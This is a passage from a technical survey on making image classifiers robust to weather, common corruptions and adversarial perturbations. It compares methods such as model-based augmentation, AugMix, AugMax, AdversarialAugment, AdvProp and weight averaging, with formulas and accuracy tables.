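Matching pairs are hard to collect for weather because nobody can photograph the same street at the same moment with and without snow. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) need only two separate, unlabeled collections, such as traffic signs in clear weather and other traffic signs in snow. They train an image-translation network called MUNIT to separate an image's content from its conditions. They then keep the content and vary the conditions, which they describe with two to eight numbers.

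They train classifiers on the generated images together with the clean ones, in three ways:

- **Model-based data augmentation (MDA)** trains on several random versions of each image.
- **Model-based robust training (MRT)** draws several random versions and trains on the one with the highest loss.
- **Model-based adversarial training (MAT)** uses the gradient to search for the worst version.

The table gives accuracy in percent under conditions that the classifier's original training images lacked. "Pixel-norm" is ordinary adversarial training.

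| Test condition | Standard | Pixel-norm | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, snow | 52.0 | 53.0 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 72.3 |
| Traffic signs, haze | 57.2 | 50.9 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 74.6 |
| Traffic signs, rain | 62.6 | 62.3 | 73.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |
| German traffic signs, low to high brightness | 40.3 | 34.7 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 64.8 |
| House numbers, low to high brightness | 30.5 | 36.2 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 52.2 |

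Every model-based method beat both standard and pixel-norm training on these tests, but no method was always best. The gradient search did much better than the other model-based methods on the German signs but much worse on the house numbers. In another test on house numbers, raising the number of search steps from one to ten lowered MAT's accuracy from 81.9% to 75.7%. Robey and colleagues conclude that random sampling usually works better than gradient search for natural changes, though not for pixel perturbations.

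The results also depend on the quality of the generator. When Robey's group stopped training the generator very early, it produced random noise, and the classifier did no better than a standard one. Accuracy rose as the generated images became more realistic.

### Traffic signs in snow and rain

*From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods over five training runs each. The comparison included AugMix and adversarial training with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Each classifier was a small network trained on 19,610 clean images and their altered copies. The images came from CURE-TSR, a collection of real and computer-generated traffic signs in 14 classes, with five severities of snow and rain.

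In the heaviest snow, accuracy fell below 70% with standard and pixel-norm training and to about 55% with AugMix, while the three model-based methods (MDA, MRT and MAT) reached about 76%. Accuracy was lower in the heaviest rain, at 57.9% with standard training, 54.0% with pixel-norm training and 29.7% with AugMix. MDA and MRT were only slightly better than standard training, at 59.2% and 59.5%, and MAT reached 62.8%.

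Those model-based networks had trained on generated rain of the highest severity. Training on much milder rain, at severity 2, raised accuracy in the heaviest rain to 66.1% for MDA and 70.2% for MAT. For snow, however, training at the highest severity gave two or three more points. Matching the severity of the test images is therefore not always best, perhaps because the heaviest generated rain hides too much of the sign.

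The model-based networks were also better calibrated. At the highest severity, their expected calibration error was about 20% in snow and 20–22% in rain, compared with more than 30% for the other methods. An error of 20% is still large and means that the networks remained highly overconfident in bad weather.

The gradient search improved accuracy in rain but not in snow. In the heaviest rain, the best MAT network beat the best MDA network by 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.0 to 7.2. In snow, the two differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. MAT takes ten gradient steps through the generator for each batch, while MDA makes a single random draw. MAT was the slowest to train, followed by MRT, MDA, pixel-norm training and standard training. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues also tried starting the gradient search from a random or deliberately difficult version, but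 this took more computation and gave no clear benefit. They recommend MDA when computation is limited.

### Whether the gains reach other corruptions

There is good evidence that the gains from training on generated weather extend beyond the conditions seen in training to stronger forms of the same corruption. Robey and colleagues trained generators on mild weather and tested classifiers in severe weather. In the heaviest haze, MRT reached 70.1% accuracy, against 47.5% for standard training, even though the standard network had trained on labeled images of mild haze.

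The gains also extend to new object classes. A generator that learned fog from ten ImageNet classes raised accuracy in fog on 50 other classes from 8.7% to 24.6%, and a contrast generator raised accuracy on low-contrast images from 41.1% to 50.0%. Pixel-norm training does the most harm on fog and low contrast, so including them in the perturbation set can turn a loss into a gain. AugMix scored below 2% on three of the experiment's five corruptions, no better than guessing among 50 classes, so its training or testing probably failed.

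Accuracy gains shrink more when the generator was trained on a different collection of images. MDA raised accuracy on snowy traffic signs by 22.5 points with a generator trained on such signs, but by only 10.2 points with one trained on ImageNet images with artificial snow.

There is much less evidence about different kinds of corruption. In Wong and Kolter's experiment, training with the generator raised accuracy on the three new corruptions from 68.1% to 89.9%. But one of these, Gaussian blur, closely resembles the defocus blur in the training set, and the set covered 12 corruptions, so most new ones would resemble something in it. AugMix and ℓ2 adversarial training reached about 83% on the new corruptions without using any corrupted images, about seven points below the generator. Wong and Kolter caution that robustness to one perturbation set need not extend to another. Kireev and colleagues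 cite similar evidence from Mintun and colleagues (2021), who found that augmentations work best when they look like the test corruptions.

A more direct test would train on one type of weather and measure accuracy in another. Robey's and Martínez-Martínez's groups both included snow and rain in their studies but did not report such a result. Scores from generators trained on CIFAR-10-C or ImageNet-C corruptions are not comparable with RLAT's 84.1%, because those generators learned from the benchmark's own corruptions.

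## Choosing the hardest augmentation

Some methods keep the worst-case search of adversarial training but use it to improve accuracy on corrupted images. They search for the hardest kind of noise, the hardest mixture of ordinary image edits, or the most damaging change to an image-processing network. Unlike the generators in the previous section, they do not learn from corrupted photographs. They mostly avoid the large drops in accuracy on fog and contrast that come with pixel-norm training. It is less clear how much the search contributes, because random versions of the same augmentations already work well.

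### AugMix, the random baseline

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced the random method that later papers use as a baseline. AugMix makes three altered copies of a training image x. Each copy goes through a chain of one to three randomly chosen edits, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of color levels). AugMix then blends the copies with one another and with the original:

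$$x_{\text{mix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,T_i(x), \qquad \sum_{i} w_i = 1$$

T_i is the i-th chain of edits. The method draws m and the weights w_i uniformly at random from their permitted values. A long chain of edits can make the object unrecognizable, so using short chains and mixing in part of the original image help to prevent this.

The full method makes two such blends and adds the consistency loss mentioned earlier, which compares the predictions for all three images:

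$$L(p,y)+\frac{\lambda}{3}\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\Vert \bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p_1\Vert \bar p)+\mathrm{KL}(p_2\Vert \bar p)\Big)$$

Here p, p₁ and p₂ are the predicted probabilities for the original and the two blends, and p̄ is their average. Across four network designs, the average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 71.0% with standard training, 72.8% with adversarial training and 87.5% with AugMix.

### Adversarial noise training

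Rusak and colleagues found that Gaussian noise helped on ImageNet-C while public adversarially trained networks did badly, so they combined random noise with a worst-case search. In their method, a small generator network g turns random numbers z into noise, and training adjusts the generator's weights φ to make the noise as confusing as possible for the classifier:

$$\min_\theta\,\max_\phi\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim N(0,I)}\left[L\big(\theta,\,\mathrm{clip}(x+g_\phi(z)),\,y\big)\right],\qquad \lVert g_\phi(z)\rVert_2=\varepsilon$$

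The search is much more restricted than in ordinary adversarial training. The generator does not take the image as input, so it cannot place noise along an object's outline. It also processes each pixel separately, so the noise is independent across pixels and the generator can learn only the distribution of its values. Such noise can obscure an object but cannot form the shape of a different one. Rescaling gives every noise pattern a length of 135, the average length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 after clipping.

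Training alternates between updating the classifier and updating the generator. Half of each batch stays clean, 30% gets noise from the current generator, and 20% gets noise from earlier generators so that the classifier stays robust to them. A newly trained generator replaces the current one three times per epoch, because a generator can get stuck producing one kind of noise. Leaving out the earlier generators lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about two points.

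The search found harder noise. The median length of noise needed to make a standard ResNet-50 misclassify an image was 39.0 for Gaussian noise but about 16 for adversarial noise. Training on adversarial noise raised the second figure to 95.4, while training on Gaussian noise raised it to 31.8.

The gains on ImageNet-C were much smaller. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50. In the version with linked pixels, the generator can also create patterns up to three pixels wide, and the noise is about half as long.

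| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C | The 12 other than noise | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 46 | 39 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9 | 49.4 | 47.1 | 44 | 39 |
| Adversarial noise | 76.0 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 44 | 43 |
| Adversarial noise, linked pixels | 76.1 | 50.4 | 47.0 | 44 | 41 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 48.3 | 50.4 | 47 | 51 |

Adversarial noise beats Gaussian noise of the same size by 1.7 points overall but by only 0.6 on non-noise corruptions. Adversarial noise with linked pixels does no better than Gaussian noise on those corruptions as a group, although it gains four points on snow, which its patterns resemble. On MNIST-C, adversarial and Gaussian noise both reach 92.4%.

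Even the small gain may come more from the variety of noise than from continuing to search for the hardest noise. The generators settled on many different distributions during training. A classifier trained on noise drawn at random from these distributions did almost as well, scoring 51.1% overall and 47.3% excluding the noise corruptions. Training with a generator that had only 12 parameters reached 49.5%, about the same as training with Gaussian noise.

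The method avoids the main drawback of pixel-norm training. Clean accuracy hardly changes, and accuracy in fog falls by two points, compared with 40 for the public adversarially trained ResNet-50. Fine-tuning took 80 epochs, compared with 30 to 90 for Gaussian noise, and the generator updates required additional computation.

### AugMax and the hardest mixture

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, kept AugMix's random edits and searched only for the worst way to blend them:

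$$\max_{m,\,w}\;L\Big(\theta,\; m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,T_i(x),\;y\Big),\qquad 0\le m\le 1,\;\; w_i\ge 0,\;\;\sum_i w_i=1$$

The search covers four numbers per image. It takes up to ten gradient steps on the CIFAR datasets and five on ImageNet. AugMax keeps the weights w valid by passing three unrestricted numbers through a softmax, which makes them positive and scales them to add up to 1. The result is always a blend that AugMix could have produced, so AugMax preserves the label about as well as AugMix does.

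AugMax images vary more than AugMix images, so Wang and colleagues also changed the network's normalization layers. In each layer, half of the channels use averages from the single image being processed, and the other half use batch averages, computed separately for clean and AugMax images. This design, called DuBIN, improves accuracy even with AugMix, so a fair test of the search must use the same normalization for both methods. The table gives accuracy in percent for one network design, averaged over three runs.

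| Normalization | CIFAR-10-C, AugMix | CIFAR-10-C, AugMax | CIFAR-100-C, AugMix | CIFAR-100-C, AugMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate batch averages only | 89.11 | 89.60 | 64.07 | 65.06 |
| DuBIN | 89.74 | 90.67 | 65.02 | 66.35 |

The search adds 0.5 to 1.3 points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, because the AugMax runs behind it had a standard deviation of 0.62. AugMax with DuBIN scores 1.7 points higher on CIFAR-10-C than AugMix with ordinary batch normalization, which scored 89.01%, but almost half of that gain comes from DuBIN. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-18 improved from 34.6% with AugMix to 35.0% with AugMax and DuBIN, while its clean accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.6%.

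What to search matters more than whether to search. Wang and colleagues also searched for the worst strength of each edit, such as the angle of a rotation. The table shows a ResNet-18's accuracy in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| AugMix (no search) | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Worst blend, random strengths (AugMax with DuBIN) | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| Worst strengths, random blend | 72.4 | 56.9 |
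| Worst strengths and worst blend | 56.6 | 38.7 |
| PGD adversarial training | 60.9 | 47.7 |

Searching for both the strengths and the blend produced a network that did almost ten points worse on corrupted images than one trained the standard way. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the full search repeatedly finding similar hard images, which removes the variety that makes AugMix work. The strongest edits may also remove too much of the object, which would help explain the 21-point drop in clean accuracy.

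AugMax trains quickly for a worst-case method. One epoch on ImageNet took 2,669 seconds with standard training, 3,622 with AugMix, 5,264 with AugMax and 37,162 with PGD adversarial training.

### Perturbing an image-to-image network

AugMix and AugMax need a hand-picked list of edits. Calian, Stimberg and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations*, instead pass the image through a network that normally returns nearly the same picture, such as one built for compression or for sharpening small images. Slightly changing that network's weights distorts its output. Their method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), searches for the most harmful change to the weights:

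$$\max_{\delta}\;L\big(\theta,\;c_{\omega+\delta}(x),\;y\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\nu\,\lVert\omega_i\rVert_2\;\text{ for every layer } i$$

Here c is the image-to-image network, ω_i are the weights of its layer i, and δ_i is the change to them. With ν = 0.015, no layer's weights can change by more than 1.5% of their size. As with RLAT, shortening δ is enough to bring it back into the allowed set.

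Even a small change to the weights can occasionally ruin an image. AdA therefore compares the result x̂ with the original x using SSIM, a measure of how similar the local structure of two images is. If the difference exceeds a set limit, AdA replaces x̂ with the blend (1 − γ)x + γx̂, choosing γ to bring the difference down to the limit.

Calian and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer the worst case. Suppose that the unknown test corruptions follow some distribution α and that the image-to-image network can produce all of them without changing the label. Then:

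$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\alpha}\left[L(\theta,c_{\omega+\delta}(x),y)\right]\;\le\;\max_{\delta}L(\theta,c_{\omega+\delta}(x),y)$$

A low worst-case loss therefore guarantees a low average loss under the test corruptions, however common each one is. Random training gives no such guarantee with limited data, because it may rarely sample the corruptions that matter. To test whether the assumption is realistic, the researchers adjusted the weights of two image-to-image networks to imitate each CIFAR-10-C corruption. Both came close for most corruptions but not for brightness or snow.

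Comparisons of AdA with its two natural random counterparts lead to opposite conclusions about the value of the search. The first counterpart is AdA's random starting point without any gradient steps. The second is DeepAugment, which distorts the weights and activations of two of the image-to-image networks that AdA also uses, with a long list of hand-designed operations such as zeroing or negating weights. The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, with EDSR, a network for enlarging images, as AdA's image-to-image network.

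| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2 | 70.6 | 83.0 | 71.4 |
| ℓ2 adversarial, radius 0.5 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 66.1 | 55.2 |
| AdA, random start only | 91.0 | 71.7 | 83.7 | 71.8 |
| AdA, ten gradient steps | 93.4 | 84.5 | 88.2 | 85.1 |
| DeepAugment | 92.6 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| DeepAugment and AdA | 91.2 | 87.6 | 86.8 | 88.6 |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 87.7 | 92.8 | 94.0 |
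| AugMix and AdA | 96.2 | 90.6 | 92.4 | 94.7 |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 95.4 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| AugMix, DeepAugment and AdA | 94.9 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 93.8 |

Searching for the hardest change instead of choosing one at random raises accuracy by almost 13 points within AdA's small limit. Random changes of 1.5% probably do too little to the image, since most directions in a space of more than a million weights are nearly harmless. DeepAugment makes larger random changes and beats AdA by 3.5 points without any search. Adding AdA to DeepAugment lowers accuracy slightly, and adding it to AugMix and DeepAugment together gains only 0.2 points. The standard network's clean accuracy is unusually low, so some of the improvement over standard training may come from better training in general.

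AdA raises accuracy on both fog and contrast, while ℓ2 adversarial training lowers it by about 16 points on each. A worst-case search can therefore raise or lower accuracy on these corruptions, depending on which changes the attacker can make.

AdA helps more on ImageNet-C. Adding it to AugMix and DeepAugment lowered the mCE from 70.1 to 64.3 with EDSR and to 62.9 with four image-to-image networks. The EDSR result better isolates the effect of the search, because DeepAugment already uses that network. Average accuracy, calculated from the published errors, rose by 4.2 points, from 45.9% to 50.0%. But accuracy on pixelation rose from 35.8% to 64.9%, and pixelation and JPEG compression together account for more than 60% of the gain. Accuracy on the other 13 corruptions rose by an average of 1.8 points, though accuracy on fog fell by 2.3 points.

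The search takes a lot of computation because each gradient step needs a forward and a backward pass through both the classifier and the image-to-image network. DeepAugment needs only a single forward pass, which researchers can run before training. Every image in the search also needs its own altered copy of the weights, about 1.4 million numbers for EDSR. To reduce the computation on ImageNet, Calian and colleagues trained on images of 128 by 128 pixels and took only three gradient steps.

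Random methods have since reached higher scores on CIFAR-10-C. The best result was 92.2% for AdA and 92.1% for AugMax, while a combination of random augmentations that Siedel and colleagues tested in 2025 reached 93.5%. The networks differ, so the scores don't show which augmentation is better, but they do show that a high score doesn't require a worst-case search.

### When training edits resemble test corruptions

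All these methods may owe part of their success to edits that resemble the benchmark's corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues left noise, blur, and changes to contrast, color, brightness and sharpness out of AugMix, but some similarities remain. Rusak and colleagues point out that posterized images look much like heavily compressed JPEGs. Blending shifted copies of an image also produces something like motion blur.

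Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this effect. They described each edit or corruption t by f(t), the average change it causes in the last hidden layer of a standard network. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average to the closest of many sampled edits:

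$$d=\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\big\lVert f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\rVert_2$$

The minimum matters because a network can learn from rare examples. Networks trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur kept a low error on impulse noise until almost none of the training images contained it. Across CIFAR-10 networks each trained with one of the 512 combinations of nine basic edits, the rank correlation between the minimum distance and the test error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

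Mintun and colleagues tested how far the gains extend by building 30 new corruptions and keeping the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that made the corruptions equally hard for a standard network. The table gives a ResNet-50's accuracy in percent on both sets, with the gain over standard training in parentheses. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to part of each image, and the adversarial noise is the version with linked pixels.

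| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 41.9 | 42.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 50.7 (+8.8) | 43.4 (+1.1) |
| Adversarial noise | 51.2 (+9.3) | 46.1 (+3.8) |
| AugMix | 50.8 (+8.9) | 47.6 (+5.3) |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 (+11.5) | 49.0 (+6.7) |
| AugMix and DeepAugment | 59.0 (+17.1) | 51.7 (+9.4) |

On the new corruptions, every method loses a large part of its gain. Adversarial noise training keeps about 40%, and AugMix about 60%. Most of what adversarial noise training keeps comes from one new corruption, a kind of noise that Mintun and colleagues consider similar to impulse noise. On the other nine, its average accuracy is only 0.6 points higher than with standard training. Several networks that rely on other methods, such as larger training sets, showed no consistent drop on the new corruptions, so the new set is not simply harder.

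The comparison does not include AugMax or AdA. AugMax and AugMix use the same edits, so any overlap with the benchmark should help both about equally. The gain of about one point from the search is therefore probably real. AdA's large gain on pixelation is more doubtful, because EDSR enlarges low-resolution images, and altering its weights may produce something close to the pixelation in the test.

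Mintun and colleagues recommend tuning a method on one set of corruptions and running the final test on a dissimilar set. The benchmark's four extra corruptions are too similar to its test set to be used for tuning.

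## Training for attacks and corruptions at the same time

On CIFAR-10, averaging the weights of networks trained on clean and attacked images has given higher clean, corruption and adversarial accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. Such complete evidence is rare, since the results for many methods that aim at general robustness cover only corruptions or only attacks, or come from tests against a weak attack.

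All three scores matter because a method can improve one by lowering another. For example, the small training radii that suit corruptions should offer little protection against attacks at the usual 8/255, so changing the radius only trades one kind of robustness for the other. A better method has to improve robustness to attacks or corruptions over the same baseline without reducing robustness to the other.

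### AdvProp and separate normalization

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, used adversarial images to improve accuracy on clean ones. Earlier attempts to train ImageNet networks on a mixture of the two had lowered clean accuracy, and Xie's group blamed batch normalization. During training, batch normalization layers use the mean and variance of the current batch. Clean and adversarial images produce different means and variances, so the values from a mixed batch fit neither kind.

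Their method, AdvProp, gives the network a second, auxiliary set of normalization layers. For each batch, it attacks the clean images through the auxiliary layers. It then passes the clean images through the main layers and the adversarial images through the auxiliary ones, and trains on the sum of the two losses:

$$L(\theta,\mu_{\text{main}},v_{\text{main}};\,x,y)\;+\;\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,\mu_{\text{aux}},v_{\text{aux}};\,x+\delta,y)$$

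The network uses all its other weights θ for both kinds of image. After training, AdvProp discards the auxiliary layers, so the finished network is the same size as a standard one.

Xie and colleagues tested AdvProp on eight EfficientNet image classifiers, from the small B0 to the large B7, with ℓ∞ radii of one to four pixel levels. The mCE on ImageNet-C fell for all eight, by 2.1 to 7.0 points. For B7 it fell from 59.4 to 52.9, while clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which reduces the computation the method needs, reports similar gains from its own run of AdvProp on a ResNet-50, of 0.8 points on clean images and 6.5 on ImageNet-C.

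Xie's group ran clean test images through each set of normalization layers to measure how much the two kinds of image differ. B0 had 77.1% accuracy with the main layers and 73.7% with the auxiliary ones. The gap was smaller for B7 (85.2% and 83.3%), which suggests that large networks can handle a mixture of the two kinds more easily.

The separate layers account for only part of the gain. B7 trained on the same mixture with a single set of layers had an mCE of 56.0 and a clean accuracy of 85.1%, so the mixture alone produced just over half of the improvement in mCE. On a ResNet-50, however, training with a single set of layers lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4.

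Those comparisons fixed the radius at four pixel levels, which may have been too large for the simpler method. Kireev and colleagues tuned the radius for each method on CIFAR-10, and most of AdvProp's advantage disappeared:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Calibration error on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial, radius 1/255 | 93.3 | 82.7 | 10.8 |
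| AdvProp | 94.7 | 82.9 | 10.1 |

On CIFAR-10, AdvProp recovered 1.4 of the 1.8 points of clean accuracy lost to adversarial training, but it added only 0.2 points on corrupted images. So nearly all of the corruption gain on CIFAR-10 comes from training on slightly perturbed images, with or without separate normalization. Kireev's group did not report AdvProp results on ImageNet-100, so its larger advantage on ImageNet could still be real.

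AdvProp uses a worst-case search to improve average performance, so it belongs with the augmentations in the previous section and is not a defense against attacks. Training never requires the main layers to classify an adversarial image correctly, and Xie and colleagues report no adversarial accuracy.

### Perturbations at several scales

Vision transformers usually do without batch normalization, so AdvProp does not apply to them directly. Herrmann and colleagues (2022) developed pyramid adversarial training for these networks. It builds each perturbation from patterns at several scales. *Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) writes the perturbation and the training loss as:

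$$\delta=\sum_{s\in S} m_s\,C_B(\delta_s),\qquad L(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

Here S is the set of scales, δ_s is the pattern at scale s, C_B limits its size and m_s sets its strength. A fine pattern can change neighboring pixels in opposite directions, while a coarse one shifts a whole block of pixels together, so the attack can produce some of the broad variation that small pixel-by-pixel perturbations lack.

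Herrmann's version searches for a new perturbation for each image. The universal version keeps one set of patterns for the entire dataset and updates it with gradients that training has to compute anyway. In one comparison, Herrmann's version raised a transformer's clean accuracy by 0.6 points in 36.5 hours of training, and the universal version raised it by up to 2.0 points in 26.6 hours. With different augmentation, the baseline was much stronger, at about 79.8%, and the universal version gained at most 0.4 points. These results cover only clean images, so they do not show whether these patterns help with fog or protect against attacks.

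### Attacks that change a visual vocabulary

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training*, changed the adversarial images instead of the network. They noted that adversarial training often improves language models, and suggested that this is because text consists of separate symbols. A harmful change to a sentence can therefore look like a real typing error, whereas a pixel perturbation doesn't look like anything a camera would record.

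Discrete adversarial training (DAT) gives images a similar vocabulary. It uses VQGAN, an image generator whose encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors. VQGAN replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and its decoder turns the chosen entries back into a picture. If Q stands for this whole process, DAT computes:

$$\hat x=Q(x),\qquad \delta=\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat x}L(\theta,\hat x,y),\qquad x_{\text{adv}}=Q(x+\delta)$$

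The classifier trains on the final image. The step size α is 0.1, and δ has no norm limit because the second pass through Q turns the perturbation into a different choice of codebook entries.

An exact gradient would have to pass back through the choice of codebook entries, which is not differentiable, and through VQGAN itself, which would more than triple the memory and computation. DAT avoids both problems by using the gradient at the reconstruction x̂ as if it were the gradient at x. This is a reasonable approximation when the two images are nearly identical.

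The table shows results on ImageNet, first without DAT and then with it. The attack is FGSM, the one-step method. ViT-B is a medium-sized vision transformer, and ViT-H is a very large one.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C | Accuracy under FGSM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 → 76.5 | 76.7 → 74.2 | 12.2 → 30.7 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 → 77.1 | 53.6 → 50.8 | 27.1 → 35.3 |
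| ViT-B | 79.9 → 81.5 | 54.5 → 44.7 | 44.3 → 51.8 |
| ViT-H | 86.9 → 87.0 | 33.9 → 31.4 | 60.2 → 63.8 |

Every score improves for every network, and the gains add to those from random augmentation, as RLAT's gains added to AugMix's. But the last column is weak evidence of adversarial robustness. DeepAugment and AugMix more than double the ResNet-50's accuracy under FGSM without any adversarial training, and ViT-H reaches 60% before DAT. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that nearly all networks without adversarial robustness score below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack. It uses FGSM and PGD for its main tests because AutoAttack left so little difference between networks. DAT also takes a single gradient step in training, so networks trained with it could be resistant to little beyond one-step attacks.

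Mao and colleagues also tested on DamageNet, a collection of adversarial images that is the same for every network tested. DAT raised the plain ResNet-50's accuracy from 5.9% to 14.4%, but ViT-B's only from 45.2% to 45.7%.

The gain on corruptions is more convincing, although it may come more from VQGAN's codebook than from the attack. *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness* (2021) gave a vision transformer the codebook entries along with the image, with no adversarial step. The mCE fell from 53.5 to 46.2, about three-quarters of the gain that DAT gave ViT-B. With VQ-VAE, an older relative of VQGAN, the mCE was 50.5, and with VQGAN's entries but no image it was 55.2, worse than the original 53.5. The transformer receives the entries as input, while DAT uses them to alter training pictures, so the comparison does not establish exactly how much of DAT's gain comes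 from the codebook.

Mao and colleagues explain DAT's success much as Xie's group explained AdvProp's. In a ResNet-50, DAT images produce batch normalization averages closer to those of clean images than ordinary adversarial images do, with a correlation that peaks at about 0.95. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the largest gain came on ViT-B, which normally has no batch normalization.

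### Methods tested on attacks alone

Research on adversarial defense, conversely, often reports accuracy on clean images and under a strong attack, but not on corrupted images. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It examines training images so close to the decision boundary that a perturbation of a tenth of the usual radius changes the predicted label. Weakening the attack on these images hardly affected the trained network's adversarial accuracy and could improve its clean accuracy. Doing the same for all the other images greatly reduced adversarial accuracy.

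Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a tenth of the radius for images near the boundary. It also takes two augmented versions of each image, x₁ and x₂, attacks both to get x₁′ and x₂′, and encourages the network to satisfy:

$$f\big(\lambda x_1'+(1-\lambda)x_2'\big)\approx\lambda f(x_1)+(1-\lambda)f(x_2)$$

In this formula, f gives the predicted probabilities and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The model's prediction for a blend of attacked images should match the same blend of its predictions for the unattacked images. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, RAAT raised clean accuracy from 82.9% to 83.7% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.7% to 47.9%, averaged over three runs. Higher clean accuracy should help a little with corruptions, but a gain of less than one point would not make up for the accuracy lost on fog and contrast through adversarial training.

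In the same experiments, the gap between training methods depended on the attack. MART, another variant of adversarial training, beat PGD training by 1.8 points under a ten-step attack, but the two were level under AutoAttack.

*Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (Yan, Yin and colleagues, 2022) applies the frequency explanation to network design. It adds a pooling layer based on the Haar wavelet to a wide residual network, then trains the network adversarially. The Haar wavelet turns each two-by-two block of values into an average and three differences, which separates broad variation from fine detail. The paper reports considerable robustness to several kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and few errors in the high-frequency part of a Fourier heat map.

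Their theory concerns functions that satisfy a smoothness condition:

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\le C|\delta|^{\alpha}$$

For such a function, the wavelet coefficients at scale a are no larger than a constant times |a|^(α+1/2), so they shrink quickly at fine scales. However, the theorem assumes a smooth function, so it does not prove that the pooling layer makes a classifier smooth. If the layer does reduce the network's sensitivity to fine detail, Yin and colleagues' results suggest that it should improve robustness to noise and could reduce robustness to fog. The heat map supports at most the prediction about noise, since it does not measure accuracy on real corruptions.

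Extra training data could reduce the conflict between clean and adversarial accuracy. *Robust Alignment* draws on theorems by Schmidt and colleagues and by Alayrac and colleagues about two classes of Gaussian data with d features. One labeled example is enough to reach 1% clean error. But if an attacker can change each feature by up to ε, any method that learns from fewer than about ε²√d/log d labeled examples does hardly better than guessing. Adding about ε²√d unlabeled examples to the one labeled example is enough to reach 1% error under attack. (Both thresholds leave out constant factors.) In this setting, a shortage of data causes the loss of accuracy under attack, so generated images might help if they resemble real ones closely enough. The theorems do not cover corruptions.

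It is difficult to make a model robust to several kinds of change, even when all of them are attacks. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, including spatial distortions and color changes, at 20 strengths each. The defenses had made progress on average, but every model did worse than random guessing against its worst attack.

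### Averaging networks with different training

Wang and colleagues' *Generalist++* (2025), the weight-averaging method described earlier, comes with all three scores. With one copy of the network for clean images and one for ℓ∞ attacks, the average changes after every training step as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+0.001\big(\gamma\,\theta_{\text{adv}}+(1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{clean}}\big)$$

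γ sets the adversarial copy's share of the average and declines late in training. The copies train independently for 75 of the 120 epochs. After that, they restart from the average every five epochs, which keeps them from drifting too far apart. Restarting every epoch gave worse clean accuracy, probably because the copies had too little time to specialize. Only the average remains at the end, so the final network is no larger than usual.

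The table gives accuracy in percent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The attacks are AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 128/255.

| Training | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 84.3 | 75.2 | 44.4 | 57.0 |
| Clean and ℓ∞ losses together | 87.3 | 75.2 | 40.1 | 55.0 |
| TRADES, low weight on robustness | 87.9 | 75.1 | 40.3 | 58.0 |
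| Friendly adversarial training (weaker attacks) | 87.7 | 75.9 | 43.1 | 55.8 |
| Averaged weights: clean, ℓ∞ | 89.1 | 77.7 | 46.1 | 58.1 |
| Averaged weights: ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 86.9 | 76.4 | 46.2 | 65.1 |
| Averaged weights: clean, ℓ∞, ℓ2 | 88.0 | 77.8 | 43.2 | 63.4 |

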